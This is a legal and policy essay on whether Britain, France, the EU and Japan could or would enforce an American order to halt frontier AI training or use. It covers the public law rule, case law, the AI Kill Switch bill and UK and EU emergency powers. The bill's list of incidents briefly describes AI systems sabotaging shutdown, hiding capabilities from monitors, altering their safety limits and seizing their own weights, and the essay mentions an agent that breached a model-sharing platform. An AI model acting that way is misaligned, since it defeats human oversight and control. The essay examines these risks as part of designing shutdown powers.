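# Whether allies would enforce a national order to halt AI development

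## What a halt order is and how it could take effect abroad

A halt order is a binding government order to stop training an artificial intelligence (AI) system, running it, or giving people access to it. The United States has no statute written for that purpose, although members of Congress proposed several in 2026. A government could enforce such a law only within its own territory and reach, but a company that builds advanced AI may keep computers, staff and copies of its systems in several countries. The country that issues the order is the issuing state, and any other country where the AI project has a presence is a host state. If the host states do nothing, the work there can continue.

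Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems, and American legislators usually define it by how much computing went into a system or what that computing cost. Training is the long process of making a system, in which many specialised chips work through huge quantities of data and adjust the system's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is the use of the trained system to answer requests. The internal numbers are called model weights. The think tank CSIS explains in *Toward a Federal Framework* that they scale the signals between the network's neurons and so determine what it produces from a given input. Because the weights are stored as a file, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model in another country or, with the right code and data, continue training it there.

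### Why the order stops at the border

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. The United States routinely makes rules about conduct abroad. Its antitrust law covers foreign cartels that raise American prices, and its export controls still apply to American technology after it reaches third countries. The usual justification is that the actor is American or that the effects reach American territory.

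A state has far less power to enforce its laws abroad than to apply them to conduct there. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, ruled on Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas (the *Lotus* case). The judges let the prosecution stand because the officer had landed in Constantinople and no rule of international law forbade Turkey to try him there. But they also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. So Congress could make it unlawful for an American company to train a model in Wales, but the United States could not send a marshal there to switch off the machines without British consent, even if the order were valid under US law.

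American courts also presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A halt power might therefore fail abroad before any ally is asked to enforce it, because the drafters did not mention foreign conduct.

### Four routes into a host state

One way for the American government to give its order effect abroad is to ask a court in the host state to treat it as legally valid there (recognition) and then to back it with the host state's coercive power (enforcement). The judge decides, on legal grounds, whether this kind of foreign decision qualifies. Courts routinely do this for private disputes such as an unpaid debt, but they are much less likely to do it for an order in which a foreign government exercises its regulatory power.

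The host government can instead issue a matching order, which has the same effect but is made under its own law. The minister or regulator named in the local statute decides whether to issue it. The American order needs no legal force in the host state and serves only as a reason to act. This route depends on whether the local official already has a suitable power (Britain and the European Union have some powers that might qualify) and whether the evidence persuades that official to use it. If a parliament has to legislate first, this route could take months.

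States also help each other enforce criminal law, through mutual legal assistance and extradition. Mutual legal assistance is formal help in gathering evidence or seizing property. The US Department of Justice sends the request to a central authority in the host state, usually the Home Office in Britain and the justice ministry in France or Japan, and a local judge typically has to approve any search or seizure. Extradition delivers a person for trial and commonly takes two decisions, one by a court and one by a minister. In Britain a district judge rules before the Home Secretary does, and in Japan the Tokyo High Court rules before the justice minister. Both kinds of help often require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. Neither is designed to stop a training run, though seizing the servers or arresting the people in charge might stop one.

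Finally, the company may obey the order in every country. Its executives can choose to do this without a decision by any foreign official, under pressure from a government that can fine or sue the parent company and take its managers to court. The United States relied on this kind of pressure in June 2026, when it used export law against two Anthropic models. For a cooperative company, this is probably the fastest of the four routes, because engineers at headquarters can often cut off a service everywhere at once. But it depends on the people the order is aimed at, and a host government that objects could forbid the local subsidiary to comply.

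### The AI Kill Switch Act as a worked example

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, shows fairly precisely what a halt order might look like in statute. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It is not law; in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session before new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

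Coverage requires a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, the company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions by rule each year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

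The secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct the developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
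- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The phrase "has occurred" limits the bill to incidents that have already happened. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presented the bill as a response to two recent events, but the bill probably would not have covered either. The first was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The second was the Anthropic case, where Lieu's office described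 a worry about what the models could do. The list of incidents includes a dangerous capability only if the model hides it.

Once the secretary has made the determination, the order can require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill says these actions "may include" four things: stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. Stopping a training run is not on the list, though an official could argue that it is also proportionate. The definitions weaken that argument because they cover technology that a company already sells to others, and a model still in training usually has no customers or revenue. This is a large gap for a government that fears the next model rather than the current one.

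The procedure strongly favours speed. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and usage records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to petition the secretary for reconsideration, and the petition does not suspend the order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also seek review in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia within 60 days. (The slow part may come earlier: companies would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it.)

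Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. Both penalties would require notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the higher figure is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology. A much larger company might conceivably decide to pay rather than comply. The secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal district court to issue its own order.

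Almost none of this extends beyond the US border. The definition of a covered company has no nationality test, so on its face a French developer could qualify. But the bill expressly mentions foreign territory only in a clause that would let officials investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". An American judge applying the presumption in *Morrison* against extending US statutes abroad might well conclude that Congress meant the shutdown power to apply only domestically. The bill has no clause on foreign recognition and no procedure for asking an ally to act. After the company confirms compliance, the secretary has to verify it by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. An inspector would need consent to enter a data centre in Wales. Telemetry doesn't require an inspector, but someone at the company would have to send it. Because the penalties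 are civil and the bill creates no new crime, prosecutors would have little basis for seeking mutual legal assistance or extradition unless they found an offence elsewhere in federal law.

Other proposals would restrict training more directly but would not bring this problem any closer to a solution. CSIS found that after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024, the newer frontier AI bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left out shutdown duties. Those duties had returned by November 2026. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would create "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to Rep. Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service recorded that the sponsors released the text on 2 December as a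 discussion draft, so it is at an earlier stage than even the Kill Switch bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The draft also includes a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, which would apply to training fairly directly.

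California's plan is at an even earlier stage, consisting of recommendations rather than a statute. The state published them on 18 November 2026, and they would give it authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also include independent testing during training and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A Californian order would be even harder to extend abroad than a federal one, because the federal government conducts foreign relations and signs treaties.

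### A developer in four countries

Suppose that an American company based in California is training a frontier model and already sells access to an earlier version. It has data centres in the United States, Britain, France and Japan, each with a copy of the weights. A local subsidiary with its own staff runs each foreign site. The US government then orders the company to stop all training and inference and to cut off all access. Assume that the order is valid under American law and covers both training and the foreign sites, although the Kill Switch bill does not clearly provide for both.

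Much depends on how the company responds. If its executives obey in all four countries, the allies may only need to avoid interfering. If they close the American site but keep the foreign ones running while their lawyers argue about jurisdiction, the order fails in Britain, France or Japan unless an authority there acts. The hardest case is a subsidiary, or a handful of engineers, that breaks with headquarters and keeps working from a copy of the weights, because American pressure on the parent company would then achieve little.

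Precedents from banking, sanctions or criminal law resemble this situation only in part, but the same three tests apply to all of them.

**Speed** is the time between the issuing state's order and the activity stopping in the host state. Hours matter if a model is already causing harm, but several weeks might be tolerable for a training run with months still to go. An ally's announcement of support doesn't mark the end of this period, since machines can keep running long after it.

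One way to measure a halt order is by the share of the activity it stops. The rest is leakage, meaning the forbidden activity that continues through states or channels the order does not cover. Suppose the company does 40% of its computing in the United States and 20% each in Britain, France and Japan. An order that works only at home leaves 60% running, and if the company moves a quarter of the American work to spare machines in France, leakage rises to 70%. Even full cooperation from Britain and Japan might then only delay the work. A training run confined to a fifth of its original computing power would take roughly five times as long, but it could still finish. Leakage matters more for inference, because a single running copy of a dangerous model may be enough to do the damage.

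**Duration.** A measure can expire on a fixed date, be struck down in court, or fail when a new government takes office or the company finds a way around it. The Kill Switch bill sets no end date for an order, so at home it would last until the secretary lifted it or a court set it aside. A host state's matching order would have its own duration and be subject to that state's courts. If even one of the three allies ended its order early, the company could start again there.

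## Why courts do not enforce foreign regulatory orders

If the US government asked the High Court in London to make the company's British data centre obey the American halt order, it would almost certainly lose, however dangerous the model and however friendly the two countries. Under the public law rule, English courts will not hear an action to enforce, directly or indirectly, "a penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign State". That wording comes from Dicey, Morris and Collins, the standard English textbook on cross-border disputes, and the UK Supreme Court started from it in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2023). A halt order clearly falls within the rule because only a government can issue one.

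### Taxes, a carved door and a spy's memoirs

English judges first developed the rule in tax cases. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), India claimed capital gains tax from an English company that had sold its electricity business in Delhi and gone into liquidation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the liquidator did not have to pay, whether or not the company owed the tax under Indian law.

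Courts also refuse such claims when someone else brings them on the foreign government's behalf. The UK Supreme Court recounted a 1950 Irish case, *Peter Buchanan Ltd v McVey*, in which a director had stripped a Scottish company of its assets to avoid British tax. The tax authority had a liquidator appointed, and he sued the director in Dublin in the company's name. The Irish judge dismissed the case because everything the liquidator recovered, after costs, would have gone to the British tax authority.

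*Attorney-General of New Zealand v Ortiz* extended the argument to export controls. A London dealer had bought a carved Maori door for $6,000, taken it out of New Zealand without a permit and sold it to the collector George Ortiz for US$65,000. Ortiz later sent it to Sotheby's in London to raise a ransom for his kidnapped daughter. New Zealand issued a writ on 26 June 1978, three days before the auction, according to the Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1982). Sotheby's agreed to hold the carving back.

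New Zealand finally lost in 1983, when the House of Lords decided that under New Zealand's own statute the state became the owner only when its officials seized the carving, which they had never done. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning had gone further, saying that English courts would not enforce even an automatic forfeiture, because an export ban is an exercise of sovereign authority that stops at the border. His two colleagues preferred to call the law penal. The House of Lords declined to endorse any of these views, so *Ortiz* is weaker authority for the public law rule than its fame suggests. The chronology in *Maori Panels* shows that New Zealand was still dealing with the Ortiz family over the carving in 2014, after the collector's death.

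The Australian *Spycatcher* case is a closer parallel to a halt order because it involved two allies and a claim about national security. Peter Wright, a retired British intelligence officer, wanted to publish his memoirs in Australia. The British government sued him and his publisher in New South Wales, relying on private law duties of confidence and contract. In *Attorney-General (UK) v Heinemann Publishers Australia* (1988), the High Court of Australia rejected the claim, even though Britain and Australia share intelligence about as closely as any two countries do. The majority found that Britain was suing to protect its security service, and held that Australian courts do not enforce the "governmental interests" of a foreign state, even when the claim is based on private law.

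Both governments gained some time. Sotheby's withdrew the carving within days. Wright and his publisher promised on 17 September 1985, the same month that Britain sued, not to publish before the hearing, according to a case record held by the legal research service Lexploria. But a developer determined to finish a training run would not make such a promise. A judge can impose a temporary freeze on an unwilling defendant, but normally only if the claim has some prospect of success, which a foreign government would struggle to show now that the rule is so well settled.

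### The American rule and the Hague Convention

American courts treat foreign governments in much the same way. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), in which a creditor had won a judgment in New York under a statute that made company officers liable for the company's debts if they signed a false certificate. Maryland's courts refused to help him collect because they considered the liability a penalty. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a law is penal "in the international sense" if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public justice of the state, and that the New York statute gave a private remedy to an injured person. The daily fines in the AI Kill Switch bill would be penal under this test, since they punish disobedience and no injured creditor receives the money.

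The Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, says that American courts are "not required" to enforce foreign judgments for taxes, fines or penalties. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* says that in practice they don't, and calls this the "public law taboo". Most states have adopted one of two model statutes on foreign judgments, neither of which covers judgments for taxes or fines. Since 2000 a federal statute has let American courts enforce forfeiture judgments for certain foreign governments, but only if the US Attorney General agrees to apply for enforcement. So if the United States asked British courts to enforce its order, it would be seeking help that American courts generally refuse to give other countries.

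The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention would not require member states to enforce a foreign halt order. It obliges them to enforce each other's court decisions on the merits of civil and commercial cases, whereas a halt order comes from a minister or an agency. Its first article also excludes "revenue, customs or administrative matters". Britain and the European Union apply the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and ratification would make little difference to the enforcement of a halt order.

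A foreign regulatory order would be no easier to enforce in France or Japan. In 1990 France's highest civil court refused to hear Haiti's claim against its former dictator Jean-Claude Duvalier for looting the treasury, because the claim concerned the exercise of public power. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court declined to enforce the punitive part of a Californian damages award, reasoning that punishment is a matter for criminal law.

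### Sovereignty, embarrassment and friendly states

Judges have given two reasons for the rule. In *Taylor*, Lord Keith reasoned that collecting a tax is an extension of the sovereign power that imposed it, so a state that collects through a foreign court is asserting its authority on foreign soil. This reasoning applies the *Lotus* principle to courts. American officers may not enforce a regulatory order in England, so an English court should not enforce it for them. The other reason is that judges are badly placed to assess a foreign government's policies and might embarrass their own government by trying. The American judge Learned Hand made this argument in 1929, and American courts still rely on it.

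In 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument that the rule exists to avoid embarrassing foreign states. Lord Lloyd-Jones pointed out that English judges often have to criticise foreign states, for instance in asylum and extradition cases. A Foreign Office letter supporting an American halt order might overcome an objection based on embarrassment, but probably not one based on sovereignty. The established exception is for treaties, such as those under which states collect each other's taxes, and a treaty generally needs an Act of Parliament before it changes what English courts can do.

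Critics object that the rule protects wrongdoers even when the governments involved trust each other. When Britain tried to stop New Zealand newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, Sir Robin Cooke thought it "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security, according to the summary of *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd* (1988). The trial judge in *Ortiz* would have enforced New Zealand's law out of respect for another country's heritage and in the hope that other countries would reciprocate.

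This criticism is strongest where both countries condemn the same conduct, as with fraud or looting. It is weaker for a halt order, because two friendly governments can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, and one may have a commercial interest in stopping it. A judge with two sets of affidavits and no access to the model is not well placed to decide which government is right.

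### How far the exceptions reach

Courts have narrowed the rule since *Spycatcher*, mostly for claims that a private person could also have brought. In *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Gallery Ltd* (2007), Iran sued a London gallery for antiquities that looters had allegedly dug up in the Jiroft region and smuggled out. The trial judge rejected the claim, in part because he thought Iran was enforcing a penal and public law. The Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that Iranian law made the state the owner of antiquities before anyone found them, so Iran could sue as an owner recovering its property, even though its officials had never held the objects.

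The result would have been different if Iran had confiscated the objects from a previous owner, because a state that confiscates property must take possession of it at home before it can claim it in England. The Court of Appeal cited *Brokaw v Seatrain* (1971), in which the US government served a notice of levy on goods aboard an American ship because their owners allegedly owed tax. The notice took effect at once under American law, but it gave the government no claim in England because no official had taken possession of the goods. An American order confiscating chips in a British data centre would fail for the same reason. Model weights would be even harder to claim, because English law does not generally treat information as property.

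The *Barakat* judges gave a fallback reason that is more promising for a halt order. They said that even if Iran had been enforcing a public law, barring its claim would be contrary to public policy, and they cited several international agreements on protecting cultural heritage. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court left open whether this exception exists. American lawyers could argue that preventing a catastrophe is at least as important as returning antiquities. But states have no comparable agreements on stopping dangerous AI systems, and a judge would be unlikely to extend such an uncertain exception in an urgent hearing.

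A foreign regulator can sometimes get around the rule by seeking money for victims. In *Evans v European Bank* (2004), a receiver acting for the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sought about $7.5 million in proceeds of a credit card fraud from a bank account in Sydney. The trial judge held that the receiver was enforcing an American public law, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed because the money would go to the people who had been defrauded. The receiver still lost on unrelated grounds. Burston, in *Robb Evans of Robb Evans and Associates v European Bank Ltd* (2004), contrasts this with a Hong Kong case in which the court refused a claim by the American securities regulator even though some of the money was for investors. A halt order compensates nobody, so it would fail even under the more generous Australian approach.

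*Solo Capital* concerned an alleged fraud on the Danish tax authority. Denmark said it had paid out about £1.44 billion on 4,590 false applications for tax refunds, made on behalf of people who had never owned the shares or paid the tax. The defendants argued that the public law rule barred the claim. The UK Supreme Court let it proceed, because nobody owed Denmark any tax and a private victim of fraud could have sued in the same way. Britain's top court had not considered the rule for taxes since 1989, according to EAPIL's *SKATtered Dreams* (2023). The litigation began in 2018, so it took about five years to settle whether an English court could hear the case.

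*Pasquantino v United States* (2005) is the most useful precedent for a government with a halt order. Three men had smuggled liquor from the United States into Canada to avoid Canadian duty, and American prosecutors charged them with wire fraud. The men argued that convicting them would enforce Canadian tax law. The US Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. The United States was punishing fraud committed on its own territory under its own statute, and the majority assumed that the executive had weighed the effect on relations with Canada before prosecuting. Canada could not have achieved this result by suing for the unpaid duty and needed the American government to prosecute.

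The critics have therefore won on fraud and looting. But none of these courts compelled anyone to obey a foreign regulator's command.

### Contracts that the order makes illegal

A halt order can still affect English cases indirectly. English judges can recognise foreign public law as a fact, and sometimes that fact determines the outcome of a dispute between private parties.

In *Ralli Bros v Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), an English firm had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona and agreed to pay part of the freight on arrival. Spain then capped freight rates on jute below the agreed price. The shipowners sued in London for the difference and lost. English law governed the contract, but the payment was due in Spain, where it was now illegal, and the Court of Appeal refused to order it. The House of Lords went a little further in *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1957).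 The parties had planned to ship jute bags from India for resale in South Africa, in breach of an Indian export ban, and the judges refused to award damages when the seller failed to deliver.

For the company in the hypothetical, this matters mainly where the British site depends on something from America. Suppose the parent has agreed to send updated weights from California, or a supplier has agreed to ship chips from Texas. If the halt order forbids this, an English judge would not order either to perform and would probably not award damages. The same applies if the company has agreed to answer a British customer's requests from American servers.

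*Ralli Bros* does not excuse anyone from performing contracts that are carried out wholly in Britain, such as the data centre's lease, its electricity supply and the engineers' employment, because these remain lawful there. If the subsidiary obeys the American order and cuts off customers it serves from British machines, it may owe them damages, unless its contracts allow for a foreign government's order. So contract law could slow a training run that needs American parts or expertise, but it would do almost nothing to stop a finished model already running on a British server.

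### An English judge on the first day

If the American lawyers reached the High Court a few hours after the order, the judge could not register the order, because Parliament has created no procedure for doing so. Parliament has made exceptions only for failing banks and insolvent companies. The judge also could not order the machines shut down at the US government's request, or collect the fines. In *United States v Inkley* (1988), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce even an American civil judgment, because the debt came from a bond that a criminal defendant had given to guarantee his appearance in court.

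The Attorney General could seek an injunction from an American federal court under the Kill Switch bill, but English courts would not enforce that either. Unless a treaty or statute provides otherwise, English courts enforce foreign judgments only for a fixed sum of money, and the rule against enforcing foreign public law would also apply.

An English judge could do much more if the company itself asked for help. Suppose the American parent has obeyed the order to halt, but a few engineers in Britain keep running a copy of the weights. The parent can sue them for breach of confidence, copyright infringement or breach of their employment contracts. The judge can hear an urgent application within hours, without warning the engineers, and order them to stop. If they disobey, they can go to prison for contempt.

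The engineers would reply that the parent is only acting for the US government. An English court accepted this kind of argument in 1935, when a Spanish bank claimed securities that the exiled king had held in London and the judge decided that the bank was really asserting the rights of the Spanish Republic. But in *Williams & Humbert v W & H Trade Marks* (1986), which followed Spain's expropriation of a business group, the House of Lords refused to reject a company's claim merely because a foreign government was behind it. The parent's rights over its own secrets existed before the halt order, so its claim would probably survive. A private lawsuit could therefore be the fastest court remedy against a breakaway team, but it would not help if the parent itself defied the order.

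If the parent won't sue, the US government needs the British government to issue a matching order. That order avoids the public law rule because an English judge who enforces it is applying British law. The judge may still have to decide whether the minister had the power to make the order and used it properly, but those are ordinary questions for an English court. Governments that want a regulatory decision to take effect abroad therefore usually ask the foreign government to act, rather than its courts.

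*Taylor* and *Spycatcher* concerned what courts may do for a foreign state, so they do not show how allied governments would respond to an American order to halt AI development. A minister who finds the American evidence convincing can act on it immediately if a statute gives him the power.

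## Powers allies could use to issue a matching order

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations, is the existing British power closest to an AI halt order. No minister has ever used it. Ordinarily the King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can ban an activity, requisition or confiscate property, and authorise officials to carry out these measures themselves. On paper, the government could switch off the machines in a British data centre within hours of a request from Washington, whether they were training a model or running one.

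The law requires an emergency, meaning a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of energy, money and health care. The event causing the threat can take place abroad. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. Ministers must also urgently need new powers because their existing ones are too weak or too slow.

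The act's words "about to" would be difficult to apply to an unfinished model. In March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the act didn't suit the coronavirus pandemic because the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency. Parliament passed a separate statute instead. A training run that officials had watched for months would invite the same objection. An American halt order might help answer that objection, particularly if it came with evidence of a danger that British officials had not known about.

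The regulations would also be short-lived. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. To stop a training run with six months to go, ministers would have to renew them about six times. A court can quash the regulations if they are disproportionate.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, Britain's best-known national security power over business, lets ministers block or unwind the purchase of a company or of assets such as software. It would be little help in halting AI development, because a developer that trains its own model makes no such purchase.

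### Britain's cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting the computer systems behind essential services, would give ministers a more precise tool. They introduced it in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and the Lords began their committee stage on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It was still not law in late October, when *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the last stage for substantial amendments. Many of its reforms will need secondary legislation before they take effect, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, so royal assent alone would not give ministers all these powers.

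Clause 43 would let the Secretary of State give a binding direction to a regulated company when a compromise of its computer systems, or the threat of one, endangers national security. The Bill covers commercial data centres above one megawatt, a threshold that any site training a frontier model would easily exceed. It is less clear that the clause covers a dangerous model. A model that might break out of the data centre's controls threatens those systems, but one that is dangerous only because a customer could use it to design a pathogen does not, and the company's lawyers would argue that the clause does not apply to it.

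In August 2026 the government proposed a broader power called a vendor-related direction. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that it adapts the law ministers used to force Huawei equipment out of British 5G networks. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), the minister must judge that a company's use of someone else's goods, services or facilities in connection with its systems creates or could create a national security risk. The direction must also be necessary and proportionate. It can prohibit the use altogether, or require the company to disable or remove what it has already installed.

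The clause is not limited to suppliers with ties to hostile states, though the government says they are its main concern, and it fits the hypothetical company well. The British subsidiary and the Californian parent are separate legal persons, and the subsidiary runs its data centre on weights and software that the parent supplies. A minister could treat the parent as the vendor and forbid the subsidiary to use the parent's model for any purpose, including further training. This would be a novel use of the power, and it would probably fail if the developer rented space in someone else's data centre, because the developer would then be the operator's customer and not its supplier.

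Once the law is in force, a minister could probably give a direction within a day or two. The recipient has to belong to a class named in regulations, which both Houses normally approve beforehand. In an urgent case the minister could make the regulations at once, and they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Long parliamentary breaks don't count toward the 28 days, and if the regulations lapse, whatever officials have already done stays valid. The minister must consult the recipient and the vendor where practicable, unless consulting them would harm national security. The direction must still give the recipient reasonable time to do what it requires.

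The minister could also order the recipient not to reveal the direction. An ally acting on secret American intelligence may value this.

A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It could seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the decision was right. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, followed a recommendation from the Lords' Constitution Committee and proposed giving companies a full appeal on the merits against penalties.

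### The kill switch that ministers refused

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add an explicit shutdown power to the same Bill through an amendment known as NC12. He worked on it with a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored the amendment.

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems "used or deployed" by one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system protected by the Bill had suffered a compromise, that an AI system had contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament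 within seven days. If officials closed a site themselves, its operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation.

NC12 would also have made data centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal for an order that has to work within hours, because emergency regulations written on the day can require a shutdown but can't give staff practice in carrying it out.

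However, the amendment would have missed most training runs. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. A model still in training is normally available to neither, so it could not trigger the power. Nor could a finished model that runs on British machines but serves only foreign customers.

The minister has one indirect way to stop training. If a widely used system had already caused an emergency, the minister could close the whole data centre, including any training under way there. For the hypothetical company, an incident in Britain involving the model already on sale might justify closing the site that trains the next one. An American order based on alarming test results from the unfinished model would not be enough.

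ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. This seems wrong unless the system has already contributed to a compromise. Sobel has also introduced a separate private member's bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which addresses training more directly. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

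The Commons passed the cyber bill without NC12. Lord Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 4 September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

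A British minister can shut down British machines, but the same model can keep running in Virginia and serve British users over the internet. This is a fairly strong argument against Britain acting alone. It is much weaker against a matching order, because the American machines would already have stopped and the British ones would be part of what remains. The power to shut down British machines looks almost useless for protecting Britain when used alone, but it could be essential to making an ally's order work.

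The government chose to seek information instead. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told MPs on 12 October that ministers were considering how the Bill could guard against loss-of-control risks, for instance by having companies report near misses. Narayan added that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A week later the government tabled a clause on AI. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would allow very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run tests themselves, with sanctions for refusal. The Bill could cover a foreign developer as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre uses its model.

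Secondary legislation and consultation with industry are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so this clause is unlikely to matter for some time. It would help with a matching order mostly by providing evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, but by agreement with the developers. A government with a legal right to inspect and test would depend less on American claims about a model when deciding whether to stop it.

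### European customers and European machines

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

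The procedure can be slow or fast. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and then evaluate the model itself, perhaps after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer binding commitments. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can shorten or drop this period in urgent cases. The developer can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

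This power would do little to stop a training run, because the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trains an unreleased model in France is largely outside the act, even if the model is more dangerous than anything on sale. The Commission could argue that a developer's duty to manage the risks of a released model covers the model's whole life, including later rounds of training. That argument might cover an update to the version already on sale, but it would be much harder to apply to a separate successor.

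Restriction and withdrawal concern the European market, so the Commission's power is mainly to stop sales there, not to shut down data centres. The French data centre could in principle cut off its European customers and continue to serve Brazil and India.

Data protection law has come closer to stopping training. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order against X, the social network, which was using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend that use of the data, and it later made the commitment permanent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, an authority can ban the processing of personal data. But a developer could remove the disputed data and continue training, as X did. The authorities are also independent by law, so a prime minister who wanted to help Washington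 could not order one to act.

Italy's 2023 order against OpenAI did not spread to other EU countries, although their regulators had the same powers. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy the next day. Service resumed on 28 April after OpenAI had made changes. Regulators in other EU countries enforce the same regulation, and several opened inquiries, but they set up a joint task force instead of imposing bans of their own. However, the danger was much less serious than the kind that would lead to a halt order.

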